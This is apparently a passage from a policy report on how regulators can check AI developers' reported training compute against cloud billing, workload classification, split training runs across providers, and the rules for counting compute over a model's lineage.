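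The estimate is this close because Meta had separated the hours for this model from everything else. The model card also lists two smaller Llama models, and the three together took 39.3 million hours. A regulator with only that total would have calculated a ceiling of 1.4 × 10^26. Meta trained the large model on up to about 16,000 chips in a cluster of 24,000. A bill for the whole cluster over the same period would have given a ceiling of about 1.6 × 10^26.

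### What the ceiling can disprove

The upper limit is most useful when it is below a threshold, such as 10^25 FLOP. To perform that much computation in 90 days, a developer needs about 1,300 H100s running constantly at their 16-bit peak, or 650 at their 8-bit peak. If a developer rented fewer than 650 H100s for those 90 days, a regulator can rule out that it reached the threshold on them, without knowing their utilisation or what they were used for.

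The upper limit holds only if the regulator knows about all the developer's hardware, including any it owns, and has records for the whole training period. Some compute that counts under EU rules may also be missing from the developer's bills. The Commission's guidelines count the compute used to generate training data that isn't publicly accessible, even data the developer later discards. If the developer bought this data from another company's model, that compute ran on someone else's chips. The guidelines also count the compute used to produce any existing model weights the developer built on, so a developer that started from someone else's large model could have a small rental bill but a large compute total.

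In the 8,000-chip example, the ceiling rules out crossing the US threshold of 10^26 if the developer trained in 16-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers, the ceiling rises to 1.2 × 10^26, slightly above the threshold. But the developer would have needed about 81% utilisation for the whole 90 days to reach the threshold, so a regulator could still reasonably dismiss that possibility.

A reported figure above the ceiling can't be right if the list of suppliers is complete and the regulator has used the correct peak speed. Suppose the developer had reported 8 × 10^25 FLOP. It might have made a mistake, exaggerated to impress investors, or used chips that the regulator didn't know about. The last possibility makes the comparison worthwhile even though few developers have a reason to overstate their compute to a regulator. A figure below the ceiling can also be implausible. For example, 5 × 10^25 FLOP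 would require 80% utilisation for the entire rental, which is about the most that an H100 can sustain even in a simple matrix multiplication.

Disproving a figure below the ceiling is much harder, because a developer can always say that the remaining capacity was idle or used for something else. Unfortunately, the incentive is to under-report. The ceiling still limits how much a developer can under-report. In the example, the true figure could be at most seven times the reported one, or about four times if the regulator assumes that utilisation was no higher than 60%.

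An honest developer can't easily prove that it stayed below the threshold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes two main ways to show that chips did not take part in a large training run. The developer can show that the chips were incapable of it, or that enough of their hours went to other jobs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for building verification into chips, would have a developer prove what each of its jobs was and show that the jobs account for its data centres' full capacity.

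In the example, even if the developer proved that 11.03 million hours went to experiments, users and idle time, the remaining 6.25 million hours of training would have a 16-bit ceiling of 2.25 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice the threshold. Training would have to take fewer than 2.8 million hours for that ceiling to fall below 10^25 FLOP. An honest developer this close to the threshold therefore also needs a reliable record of its chips' utilisation.

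### What would give a lower limit

To disprove an understated figure, a regulator needs a lower limit on training compute. It has to know a minimum number of hours that went into the run and a minimum speed at which the chips worked during those hours.

Measured utilisation can be used to calculate the chips' actual speed. But Heim and colleagues warn that even direct hardware measurements give only an upper limit for a particular job, because some of the operations may belong to other work. If the provider measured average utilisation of 40% across the whole rental, the maximum compute that training could have used would fall from 6.2 × 10^25 to 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, but the minimum would still be unknown.

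The measurement becomes a lower limit once the provider can link it to the run. Suppose its records show that one training job occupied the chips for 12 million of the 17.28 million hours, and that utilisation averaged 40% during that job. The chips then performed 1.7 × 10^25 operations. Up to a quarter of these might be repeated calculations, which the Commission doesn't count. Subtracting the full quarter leaves 1.3 × 10^25, which is still above the threshold. If this job produced the released model, the developer's report of 9 × 10^24 must be wrong.

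A regulator can also get a rough lower limit without measuring utilisation, if there is evidence that a single synchronised job filled the allocation. In such a job, thousands of chips work in step and regularly wait for one another. Meta's paper describes tens of thousands of chips raising or lowering their power use at once, for example while the system saves a checkpoint, which caused swings of tens of megawatts. The 8,000 chips in the example could draw up to 5.6 megawatts in total, so a provider should be able to see their power use rise and fall together. A mixture of small experiments and user requests would be unlikely to produce that pattern for weeks.

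Hardware failures can also help show whether nodes were working on the same job. A single failed chip can force a large synchronised job to restart, so if a fault in one node repeatedly halted the other 999, all 1,000 were probably running one job.

If one such job ran on all 8,000 chips for the full 90 days, the developer's figure would imply utilisation of only 14.5%. At 20%, the bottom of the usual range, the total would be 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. This discrepancy would justify demanding the developer's logs, but it would not prove that the report was false. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% for pre-training at the Chinese companies, and less for reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which the model learns from scores on its own answers. The chips spend much of their time generating those answers, which is less efficient. At 5% utilisation, the same job would total 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The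 regulator would therefore also need to know what kind of training the job involved.

Sensors outside a chip might help establish how long it spent training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the electric current flowing into a chip during 23.4 hours of idling, training and answering queries. Software that had learned only from recordings of permitted work flagged at least 99.9% of the periods of forbidden training, including training disguised in five different ways. But it could miss hidden training if the operator had secretly been training during those recordings. The method detects training but doesn't count operations, so a regulator would still need a figure for utilisation.

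A provider may keep a bill for years, but it can't measure electrical current or utilisation after the run is over. The regulator would have to arrange these measurements before training starts, when it may have no reason to doubt the developer.

### What each level of records can prove

The table applies the five levels of cloud data to the 8,000-chip example. It assumes that the records are accurate.

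| Record level | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Which company held the account and when it used it | How much computation the chips performed |
| Billing | The rented chips performed at most 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP in 16-bit numbers, or 1.2 × 10^26 in 8-bit | How much of this capacity the developer used, and for what |
| Cluster | Whether the chips were busy, and often whether they worked together on one job | The exact number of operations, and whether the job produced the released model |
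| Node | How many operations the chips performed, if the provider recorded the right counters | Which operations belonged to the model, and how many were repeats |
| Workload | The model's active parameters and the tokens it processed, which give both an upper and a lower limit for that job | Training on hardware that the regulator doesn't know about |

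## Separating training from other work and adding up split jobs

A developer's cloud bill usually covers much more than training one model, and part of that model's training may appear on another company's bill. A regulator therefore has to sort the rented hours by type of work before adding up those spent training the same model. Researchers call this sorting workload classification, which means inferring from usage data whether a job was training, inference (running a finished model to answer requests) or something else, such as a climate simulation.

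### Signals that distinguish training

In a large training run, thousands of chips work on the same model and repeatedly combine their changes to its parameters, which causes heavy traffic on the cluster's network. During inference, each copy of a finished model can answer its users without exchanging data with other copies. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, a comparison of ways to verify limits on training, describes communication during inference as "thin and sparse".

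Other signals also differ between the three kinds of work, though every row of this table has exceptions:

| Signal | Large training run | Inference | Scientific computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips per job | Often thousands | From one to dozens per copy of the model | Varies, sometimes thousands |
| Traffic between nodes | Heavy and regular | Usually light | Sometimes heavy |
| Duration | Weeks or months | Open-ended | Often hours or days |
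| Traffic in and out of the cluster | Little once the data has arrived | A constant stream of requests and answers | Little during the run |
| Power | High, with brief dips across all the chips | Rises and falls with demand | Sometimes high and steady |
| Chip counters | Arithmetic units mostly busy | Arithmetic units often waiting for memory | Often more 64-bit arithmetic |

No single signal is enough to tell training from other work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kWh a day during training. That is an average of 150 kilowatts, which a climate simulation could also draw. Ansari found no published study that measured how often power readings would cause false alarms.

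Instruction counts can help to rule out scientific work. Ansari summarises a game-theoretic study of cloud monitoring from RAND, a US research institute, which suggests measuring the ratio of multiply-accumulate operations to all instructions. AI models constantly perform these paired multiplications and additions. Training and inference both rely on them, so the ratio is better at separating AI from other work than at separating training from inference.

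### How well classifiers work

In 2022 researchers released labelled records of jobs on MIT Supercloud, a university computing cluster, and challenged others to classify them. Ansari reports that classifiers trained on data of this kind have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, using power, network traffic, and chip and memory activity. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) cautions that such datasets don't represent the training of frontier models. As of April 2026, Ansari knew of no systematic test against customers who disguise their work.

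Two months later, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) published such a test in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They ran 1,404 jobs on nine Nvidia chip models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data-centre chip. Of these jobs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as physics simulations, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Once a second, they recorded nine readings that the chips already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and how busy the chip was. Collecting these readings didn't noticeably slow the jobs or reveal any code or data.

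Given 30 seconds of readings from a chip, their classifier was 98.2% accurate at telling whether the chip was training. It recognised 98.9% of the training periods and wrongly flagged 3.1% of the others as training. These figures cover nearly all the jobs, including 421 in which the researchers had disguised the training. But the classifier had been able to learn from similar disguises in other runs.

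In a harder test, Rahman and Tajdari withheld one family of disguises at a time and checked whether the classifier could still recognise it. Average accuracy was 95.2%, or 92.2% when they included disguises designed with knowledge of how the classifier works. Detection rates for the most difficult of those ranged from 43% to 87%. However, when the training used several chips in a data-centre node, the classifier detected at least 99.6% of it. That result is more relevant to compute thresholds, because nobody can reach them on one chip.

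Training should remain detectable because the backward pass makes it take roughly three times as much computation per token as inference. Rahman and Tajdari argue that a developer can move the extra energy this uses around but can't eliminate it without giving up the parameter updates.

The experiments were, however, much smaller than a real training run. All 1,404 jobs together used about 117 chip-hours, an average of five chip-minutes each, and none used more than eight chips. The results also depend on readings that nobody has tampered with. A cloud provider can normally collect readings through software that its customer doesn't control, but not on a bare-metal rental. Rahman and Tajdari say that trustworthy readings would then require three hardware protections: a tamper-resistant way to read the counters, signed transmission of the results, and a check that nobody has replaced the monitoring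 software.

### What classification adds to the bill

The earlier example of 8,000 H100s rented for 90 days shows how much a classifier could help. In the honest account, final training, experiments and abandoned runs took 12.25 million accelerator-hours, and serving users and idle time took the other 5.03 million. Suppose the experiments were all training of some kind and the classifier made errors at the rates Rahman and Tajdari measured. It would wrongly count about 154,000 hours of serving and idle time as training and miss about 135,000 hours of real training, so the errors would almost cancel out in the total.

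The bigger problem is that experiments also involve training, so the classifier counts them as training. It would report about 12.3 million training hours, or 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation, although the released model took only 9 × 10^24. A regulator who treated this total as the model's training compute would wrongly put the model above the EU threshold.

The classifier would still help test the developer's explanation. In the understated account, the chips spent only half a million hours serving users, so the classifier would expose the difference if the developer claimed 4 million. It wouldn't catch a developer who described the final training run as a series of experiments. The regulator needs checkpoints and run logs to detect that.

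### Why reinforcement learning is hard to classify

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores on its own answers. Writing those answers often takes over 90% of a training run's time, according to *RL Post-Training on Macs*, a post by Pluralis, which develops distributed training.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) explains that when a model writes text, the chip's memory speed limits it more than the chip's arithmetic speed. Writing an answer can therefore take more chip-hours than training on it, even though training requires more operations.

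Many developers also generate answers that they never use to update the model. In its INTELLECT-2 reinforcement learning run, the company Prime Intellect discarded groups of answers that gave the model nothing to learn from. The chips that generated answers used four times as much compute as the chips that updated the model.

The European Commission's guidelines include the compute spent on generating non-public training data, so this work should count towards the model's total. A classifier might reasonably label it as inference, because the chips generating the data are running inference. With INTELLECT-2's proportions, a regulator who counted only the chips updating the model would miss four-fifths of the compute.

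The two groups of chips can also be in different places. INTELLECT-2 coordinated more than 800 nodes over the internet, and a commercial developer could rent chips from one provider to generate text and from another to update the model. The first provider's records would then look like those of an ordinary chatbot service, and the second provider's would show a modest training job.

Network traffic might help to distinguish a chatbot service from a cluster generating answers for reinforcement learning. The chatbot service sends its answers to users and can run the same model for months, while the cluster sends its answers to the training software and regularly receives updated parameters. The classifier in Rahman and Tajdari's study didn't have network records of this kind, and the ordinary training runs they list don't include reinforcement learning, so its accuracy at distinguishing the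 two is unknown.

The simplest solution is for the developer to list the hours spent writing answers separately from those spent updating the model, with a utilisation figure for each. Applying 40% utilisation to all the hours would greatly overstate the compute, because chips run at a much lower fraction of their peak speed when writing answers.

### Most split runs are innocent

After sorting the hours, the regulator has to find all the parts of the same training run. A developer might split or reshape jobs so that they appear to fall below a reporting threshold, which is called compute structuring. The term comes from finance, where people sometimes break up a large payment to avoid a bank report.

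But large developers have good reasons to use several clusters and providers. Anthropic rents from Amazon and Google, and OpenAI from providers including Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* lists Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 among models known to have been trained across multiple clusters.

A developer might spread a training run across several sites to get enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* examines a 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites, connected by 4,800 km of optical fibre, and concludes that it is technically feasible. Epoch AI also estimates that runs longer than about nine months are economically inefficient, so a developer that wants more compute eventually has to add chips, perhaps at another site.

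A split job is therefore grounds for suspicion only if the developer left part of it out of the reported figure. The regulator should add up the parts and compare the total with that figure.

### Seferis and Fist's method

Seferis and Fist propose a way to find the parts without relying on the developer to declare them. They consider three kinds of structuring: running parts of a job one after another, running them at the same time in different places, and making training look like other work. Their method rests on five assumptions:

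- Fewer than ten cloud providers can host the training of a frontier model.
- Providers can record each job's hardware, duration, network traffic and similar measurements without looking at the customer's code or data.
- Providers can establish who their customers are.
- Providers report large jobs to each other or to a central authority, perhaps using codes in place of customers' names.
- A developer wants to finish a frontier model within about 18 months. If evading detection would take three years or more, Seferis and Fist consider the method effective, because the state of the art would have moved on.

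The assumption about the number of providers is reasonable for frontier models, but less so for the EU threshold, which a developer can reach on a smaller provider's hardware. Seferis and Fist say the exact number isn't important. More providers would make it harder to collect all the reports but wouldn't change the calculations.

In the first stage of the method, the provider sorts each job into one of three groups. If the customer declares a job to be training, the provider accepts this. Otherwise, the provider compares the job with thresholds for total operations, operations per second and the bandwidth between nodes. A job that reaches all three thresholds counts as "training", one that reaches only one or two counts as "potentially training", and one that reaches none counts as "non-training".

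For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a first-stage threshold of 10^24 total operations. It has to be much lower because several small jobs might be parts of a large one. The method counts the most operations the hardware could have performed, so an H100 job would reach 10^24 after about 280,000 accelerator-hours, or 1,000 chips running for just under 12 days.

The second stage covers all of one customer's jobs that might be training. It adds up the compute of jobs that ran one after another, and of jobs that ran at the same time if they exchanged more than a set amount of data. It then tries combinations of the two. If any total reaches the legal threshold, or its average speed reaches a separate threshold for operations per second, the authority inspects the customer.

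Suppose one customer ran these four jobs on H100s over 45 days:

| Job | Provider | Chips | Days | Most operations possible (16-bit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 20,000 | 1–20 | 3.5 × 10^25 |
| 2 | A | 20,000 | 21–45 | 4.3 × 10^25 |
| 3 | B | 12,000 | 21–45 | 2.6 × 10^25 |
| 4 | B | 10,000 | 1–45 | 3.9 × 10^25 |

Each job is above 10^24 but below 10^26. Jobs 1 and 2 ran consecutively, so the authority adds them and gets 7.8 × 10^25. Job 3 ran at the same time as job 2 and exchanged a lot of data with it, so the authority adds it too. This brings the total to 1.04 × 10^26, which is enough for an inspection. Job 4 answered users' requests and exchanged little data with the others, so the authority leaves it out.

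The inspection might well clear the customer. At 40% utilisation, jobs 1 to 3 would have performed only about 4.1 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU threshold but below the US one. The jobs might also have trained more than one model. The method can't rule this out, because it adds up consecutive jobs without checking whether the later job continued from the earlier one's checkpoint.

### Is detection "likely feasible"?

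Seferis and Fist support the claim in their title with reasoning alone. They didn't test the method on real or simulated cloud records, so nobody knows how many split runs it would find or how many ordinary customers it would flag.

The argument that a customer can disguise a training job by adding activity, but can't remove the computation that training needs, is convincing. Splitting the job and running the parts one after another doesn't hide it either, because the average speed stays the same. A provider can establish that a customer had enough chips for a large run by counting the chips it rented out, without knowing exactly what they were used for.

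However, the method seems to achieve this by flagging many customers. Seferis and Fist don't give a value for the speed threshold in the second stage, but they want it low enough that anyone staying below it would need at least three or four years to train a frontier model. Performing 10^26 operations in three years requires about 10^18 operations per second, the 16-bit peak of roughly 1,060 H100s. The customer in the example would have exceeded that speed on the first day, before there was anything to add up. Adding up jobs matters mostly when several smaller ones run at the same time.

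Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the world's AI chips were equivalent to 15.7 million H100s, so a customer with 1,060 of them may be far from the frontier. Applying the same formula to the EU threshold would mean inspecting customers with only about 106 H100s. Seferis and Fist assume that unnecessary inspections won't cost too much because few companies can afford to train a frontier model, but many more can afford 106 chips, or even 1,060. An authority would need a cheap first step, such as a short questionnaire, before sending inspectors.

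The method also starts from a single customer's identity. It can connect jobs 2 and 3 in the example only if providers A and B report to the same place and use the same code for the customer. If each provider used its own codes, the authority would see two unrelated customers, neither above 10^26. Seferis and Fist think the reporting is technically easy but politically difficult. As of December 2026, neither the US nor the EU requires cloud providers to pool reports on customers' training runs.

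In an example from RAND's study, reported by Ansari, BLOOM's 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP of training could in theory appear as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, each job would take about 7,000 H100-hours and cost about $14,000 at $2 an hour. No authority would want a report on every job that small. The jobs would also fall below Seferis and Fist's threshold of 10^24 total operations, although they might exceed the speed or bandwidth thresholds in the same proposal.

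The arithmetic in RAND's example shows that checking jobs individually isn't enough, but it doesn't show that anyone could carry out such a split unnoticed. Seferis and Fist also find individual checks insufficient, and both analyses depend on knowing the customer. RAND's study treats identity checks as independent of compute thresholds, because the important information is who the customer is and what it intends to do.

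A simpler way to deal with small jobs is for providers to keep a running total of each customer's chip-hours, with warnings at set fractions of the regulatory threshold. Egan and Heim proposed this, according to Ansari. With a running total, 58 small jobs count the same as one large job, and the provider doesn't need to look at code or data or decide which jobs were connected. This method would flag many customers who hadn't trained a large model, but so would Seferis and Fist's. A customer using several providers would have a separate total at each, and somebody would have to combine them.

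### Training across distant sites

Seferis and Fist use the traffic between jobs that run at the same time to link them. This works well for ordinary training because the sites would have to exchange updates for all the model's parameters after every step. Low-communication methods greatly reduce the traffic by letting each site take many steps alone before it shares a combined update. Epoch AI describes experiments with one such method, DiLoCo, in which sites took up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in the model's performance.

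Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their method could fail if sites could train almost independently. They consider this unlikely because, at frontier scale, even a thousandfold reduction in traffic between sites would still leave a lot, and the regular timing of the exchanges would create a recognisable pattern. Methods for training with so little communication were also unproven, as the experiments they cite used models of up to a billion parameters on four servers with eight chips each.

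These methods have since worked on much larger models. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Independent participants trained it over ordinary internet connections and earned rewards for the computing power they contributed. Lidin and colleagues call it the largest collaborative training run of its kind. The parameter formula gives about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP for the run. Each participant was expected to have at least eight B200s. Participants took 30 steps between exchanges and compressed each update more than 146-fold, from about 290 gigabytes to about 2 gigabytes.

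This makes it harder to decide how much traffic between two jobs should count as connecting them. Seferis and Fist suggest multiplying the model's size by the expected number of updates, then lowering the result by a few orders of magnitude to be safe. For a model like Covenant-72B, with at least 110,000 steps, ordinary training would send about 32,000 terabytes of updates. A participant that stayed for the whole run would have sent about 7 terabytes of its own updates, around 4,400 times less, so the threshold has to be lowered by at least four orders of magnitude. An authority should base the threshold on the known method that sends the least data, and lower it as methods improve. It should also count all the traffic leaving a job, because the Covenant-72B participants exchanged updates through a commercial storage service instead of connecting to each other directly.

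In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs conducted over the internet used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used for the largest models. The compute used in these runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier models. Epoch AI doubts that they will catch up this decade, mainly because the projects will struggle to gather enough chips.

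Legal thresholds don't rise as frontier models use more compute, though. Covenant-72B used about 1/20 of the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP and about 1/200 of the US threshold of 10^26. If 20-fold annual growth continued from March 2026, when Lidin and colleagues published their report, an internet-based run would reach the EU threshold in about a year and the US threshold in a little under two. Epoch AI thinks the fast growth could last another three to six years, based on the sizes that volunteer computing projects and the Bitcoin network have reached.

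Public projects like Covenant-72B announce their runs, so they are a smaller concern for a cross-check than a company that could use the same methods to connect a few large clusters rented from different providers. These methods would make the traffic between the clusters less noticeable, but they wouldn't reduce the hours billed. Epoch AI cites results in which going from one site to eight had the same effect on performance as cutting training compute by a third. With eight sites, the company would therefore need about 50% more compute to get an equally good model, and its providers would bill it for more accelerator-hours.

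For this reason, a regulator should rely on the hours first and use traffic as supporting evidence. If every provider reported its large customers' hours under a common identity, the regulator could compare the total with the developer's declared hours without knowing which clusters had exchanged data. Traffic would matter most when connected jobs were in the names of seemingly unrelated customers.

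## Tying rented compute to one model and its training stages

A cloud provider's records show what a customer rented during a period, but a compute threshold applies to a model. Even a regulator that had every provider's records and had separated training from other work would need to know which jobs produced the model and which of those jobs count under the law. Proposed rules for what counts differ, sometimes by enough to change whether a model exceeds the threshold.

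### How developers build a model today

A released model's lineage is the chain of checkpoints and training stages that led to it. After pre-training, the developer usually trains the model further on selected material, such as code or long documents, and then uses reinforcement learning. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training, according to Erben and colleagues. In 2025 Epoch AI reported that the compute used to train models in step-by-step reasoning was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. A regulator therefore can't ignore the later stages.

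Lineages also branch and join. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". Meta used its Llama 4 Behemoth model as the teacher for two smaller Llama 4 models. In a merge, the developer combines the parameters of several trained models, for example by averaging them. A developer can build several releases from one pre-trained base, such as a general chatbot and a coding model.

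Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP to pre-train a model on H100s at cloud provider A, then 3 × 10^24 FLOP for reinforcement learning on H100s at cloud provider B. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, which is over the EU threshold. At 40% utilisation, the pre-training appears on A's bill as 5.6 million accelerator-hours. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently, and at 20% utilisation it appears on B's bill as 4.2 million accelerator-hours. A regulator that assumed 40% for both would estimate 8 × 10^24 FLOP from A's records and 6 × 10^24 from B's. Neither estimate alone is over the threshold, although both providers reported accurately.

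The regulator could add the two figures only if it knew that the job at B started from the checkpoint that the job at A produced. The bills would look the same if the developer had trained a separate, smaller model at B, in which case it might not have had to file a notification.

### What counts towards the total

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, apart from some listed exceptions. Erben and colleagues would count the compute that directly updates the final model's parameters, plus any that creates training material tailored to the model's current state. The compute used to create this material can be very large. AlphaGo Zero, a system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 500 times as much compute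 to produce each move as to train on it.

The Frontier Model Forum would count only the compute that went into a system the developer trained at least partly "end-to-end", meaning that its components learned together. A chatbot and a separately trained safety filter would therefore be two models, even if users always get them as one product. Casper and colleagues propose the broadest count, which would include all the compute the developer used upstream of the model.

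Casper and colleagues regard exclusions as loopholes, and abandoned experiments are a good test of that view. The Frontier Model Forum excludes these experiments because the final model doesn't explicitly contain information from them. Erben and colleagues see them as contributing to the field in general. The European Commission excludes compute that helps only through "lessons learnt by humans".

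Counting experiments toward a model's training compute would make a cross-check easier in one way, because a cloud bill already includes them. But research usually takes far more compute than final training runs, and one experiment can inform several models. Developers would have to divide that experiment's compute among the models, and a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover many more models than it does now. Excluding experiments seems reasonable for a threshold meant to track capability, as long as the developer has to list the excluded jobs.

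It is harder to decide how much of a teacher model's compute to count toward the student model it helps train. The European Commission leaves out the compute used to train the teacher but includes the compute used to run it when it generates private training data. Erben and colleagues also leave out the teacher's training. They would count the compute used to run it if it gives the student "soft labels", which are probabilities for each possible answer, but not if it writes texts that could train any model. They compare such texts to an ordinary dataset, and note that an auditor would struggle to tell whether a model wrote a text, and which model it was. They also don't want to treat a company that generates its own data differently from one that buys it.

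It's doubtful whether this distinction would hold up in practice, since a developer could sometimes reuse soft labels to train another student model. It also fits the AI Act less well than the Commission's rule does, because recital 111 lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count, as Erben and colleagues acknowledge.

There is a good argument for counting the teacher's training compute too. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. A threshold that ignores the teacher can badly underestimate such a model. However, nobody knows how to work out what share of a teacher's compute to attribute to a student. If regulators always counted all of it, even the smallest student of a large teacher would exceed the threshold.

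The Commission's rule can also require a developer to estimate how much compute another company's model used. OpenAI's GPT-4o generated synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4, and Epoch AI estimates that this took compute equal to about 25% of phi-4's pre-training budget.

For merged models, the European Commission counts the compute used to produce all the weights that the developer combined. Erben and colleagues explain how to avoid counting some of it twice. If a developer pre-trains a base model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, trains two copies further with 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP each and averages their weights, the total is 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding the total training compute of each copy would give 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, because it would count the base model's pre-training twice.

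Erben and colleagues make an exception for mixture-of-experts models, in which different parts handle different inputs, when the developer builds them from existing models. They would count only the largest component's compute, because they expect the combination to use existing abilities more than it creates new ones. Ten models trained with 10^25 FLOP each would then count as 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26. They admit that a developer could use the exception to hide compute, and would reconsider it if anyone did. The Frontier Model Forum would count all ten if the developer trained them further as one system, a rule that is simpler to audit and harder to abuse.

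### The same model under four rules

Suppose the developer in the example also used 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train a larger teacher model, which it never released. It used another 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP to run the teacher to create private training data, and 2 × 10^24 FLOP on a pre-training branch that it abandoned.

| Work | FLOP | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues |
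|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 8 × 10^24 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | 3 × 10^24 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Running the teacher | 1.5 × 10^24 | Yes | Soft labels only | Probably not | Yes |
| Abandoned branch | 2 × 10^24 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Training the teacher | 2 × 10^25 | No | No | Probably not | Yes |
| **Total** | | **1.25 × 10^25** | **1.1 or 1.25 × 10^25** | **1.1 × 10^25** | **3.45 × 10^25** |

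The Forum's brief has no specific rule for teachers, but a teacher that the developer trained separately would presumably be a separate model.

All four rules put this model over the EU threshold. If pre-training had taken only 6 × 10^24 FLOP, the total would be 1.05 × 10^25 under the Commission's rule but 9 × 10^24 under the Forum's. Under Erben and colleagues' rule, the total would depend on whether the teacher had supplied soft labels or finished texts, and a cloud provider normally couldn't tell which.

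Erben and colleagues would also let developers skip detailed tracking of activities that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks about them. They reason that thresholds work on a scale of factors of ten, so a 20% error rarely matters. Such an error would matter here, because running the teacher accounts for 14% of the 1.05 × 10^25.

For now, the Commission's rule is the one to use in the EU, because the Commission will base its enforcement on it. The rule isn't binding on developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

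### Several releases from one base

The European Commission treats everything the developer does after the start of the large pre-training run as work on the same model. This stops a developer from calling each stage a new model and restarting the compute count.

How to count compute is less clear when a lineage branches. Suppose a developer pre-trains a base with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, then uses 1.5 × 10^24 to turn it into a chatbot and another 1.5 × 10^24 to turn a second copy into a coding model. Each release took 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, but all the training together took 1.1 × 10^25. The coding training did nothing for the chatbot's capabilities, which suggests keeping the totals separate, yet both releases belong to one model under the Commission's definition. Until the Commission settles this, it should ask for separate compute figures for the base and each branch.

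The Frontier Model Forum suggests that if several variants exceed a threshold, the developer should report only the best one in a fixed period, such as six months. It argues that assessing every variant would be very expensive and add little information. That may be right for safety tests, but the other variants' compute hours still appear on the cloud bill, so a regulator checking compute would need at least a one-line entry for each.

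### Models that another company has modified

The European Commission makes a company that modifies another developer's model responsible for the modified model only if the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the modification must use more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission chose a relative threshold because training on the same amount of new data takes more compute for a larger model.

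If the modifying company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold. This is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk. For other general-purpose models, it is about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a third of the level at which the Commission generally considers a model to be general-purpose.

Secrecy about the original model's training compute can therefore change the result. A company that uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to modify a model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP is well below a third of the original compute, but if it can't find out or estimate the original figure, the same work exceeds the substitute limit. The company would then have to notify the Commission, because a modified version of a model with systemic risk also counts as having systemic risk.

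The one-third test also leaves a gap just below the EU threshold. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and an independent company adds 2 × 10^24, the total is 1.1 × 10^25. But the original developer stayed below 10^25 and the second company added only 22%, so neither would have to notify under the test. This can happen whenever the original model took between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. The Commission could still argue that the changes were significant, since the test is only indicative.

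If the second company was working on the original developer's behalf, its compute would count toward the same model's total. A regulator should therefore ask who commissioned the work and who controlled the weights, as well as who paid for the chips.

### A ledger that connects hours to checkpoints

The developer could answer most of these questions with a ledger that accounts for every accelerator-hour on its cloud bills. For each large job, the ledger would list the run code shared with the cloud provider, the starting checkpoint and the checkpoint produced.

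The ledger can identify each checkpoint by its fingerprint, a short string that a hash function computes from the file. Changing even one parameter in the file produces a different fingerprint, and the developer can share the fingerprint without revealing the model. If reinforcement learning at provider B started from a file with the same fingerprint as the one pre-training produced at provider A, the ledger links the two jobs.

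For the example with the teacher, the main entries might look like this:

| Run code | Cloud | Work | Started from | Produced | Accelerator-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | B | Running the teacher | Teacher model | Training data for P1 | 2.1 million |
| P1 | A | Pre-training | Random parameters | Checkpoint 1 | 5.6 million |
| P2 | A | Abandoned branch | Early checkpoint from P1 | Checkpoint 2, unused | 1.4 million |
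| R1 | B | Reinforcement learning | Checkpoint 1 | Released model | 4.2 million |
| None | A | Small experiments and idle time | | | 1.0 million |
| None | B | Serving users and idle time | | | 1.7 million |

The entries add up to 8.0 million hours at each provider, which the regulator can compare with the bills. It can also follow the fingerprints from the released model back through R1 and P1 to random parameters. If it later changes its mind about whether running a teacher counts, it can add or remove T1 without redoing the rest. The teacher's own training would need a separate ledger, possibly covering records from years earlier.

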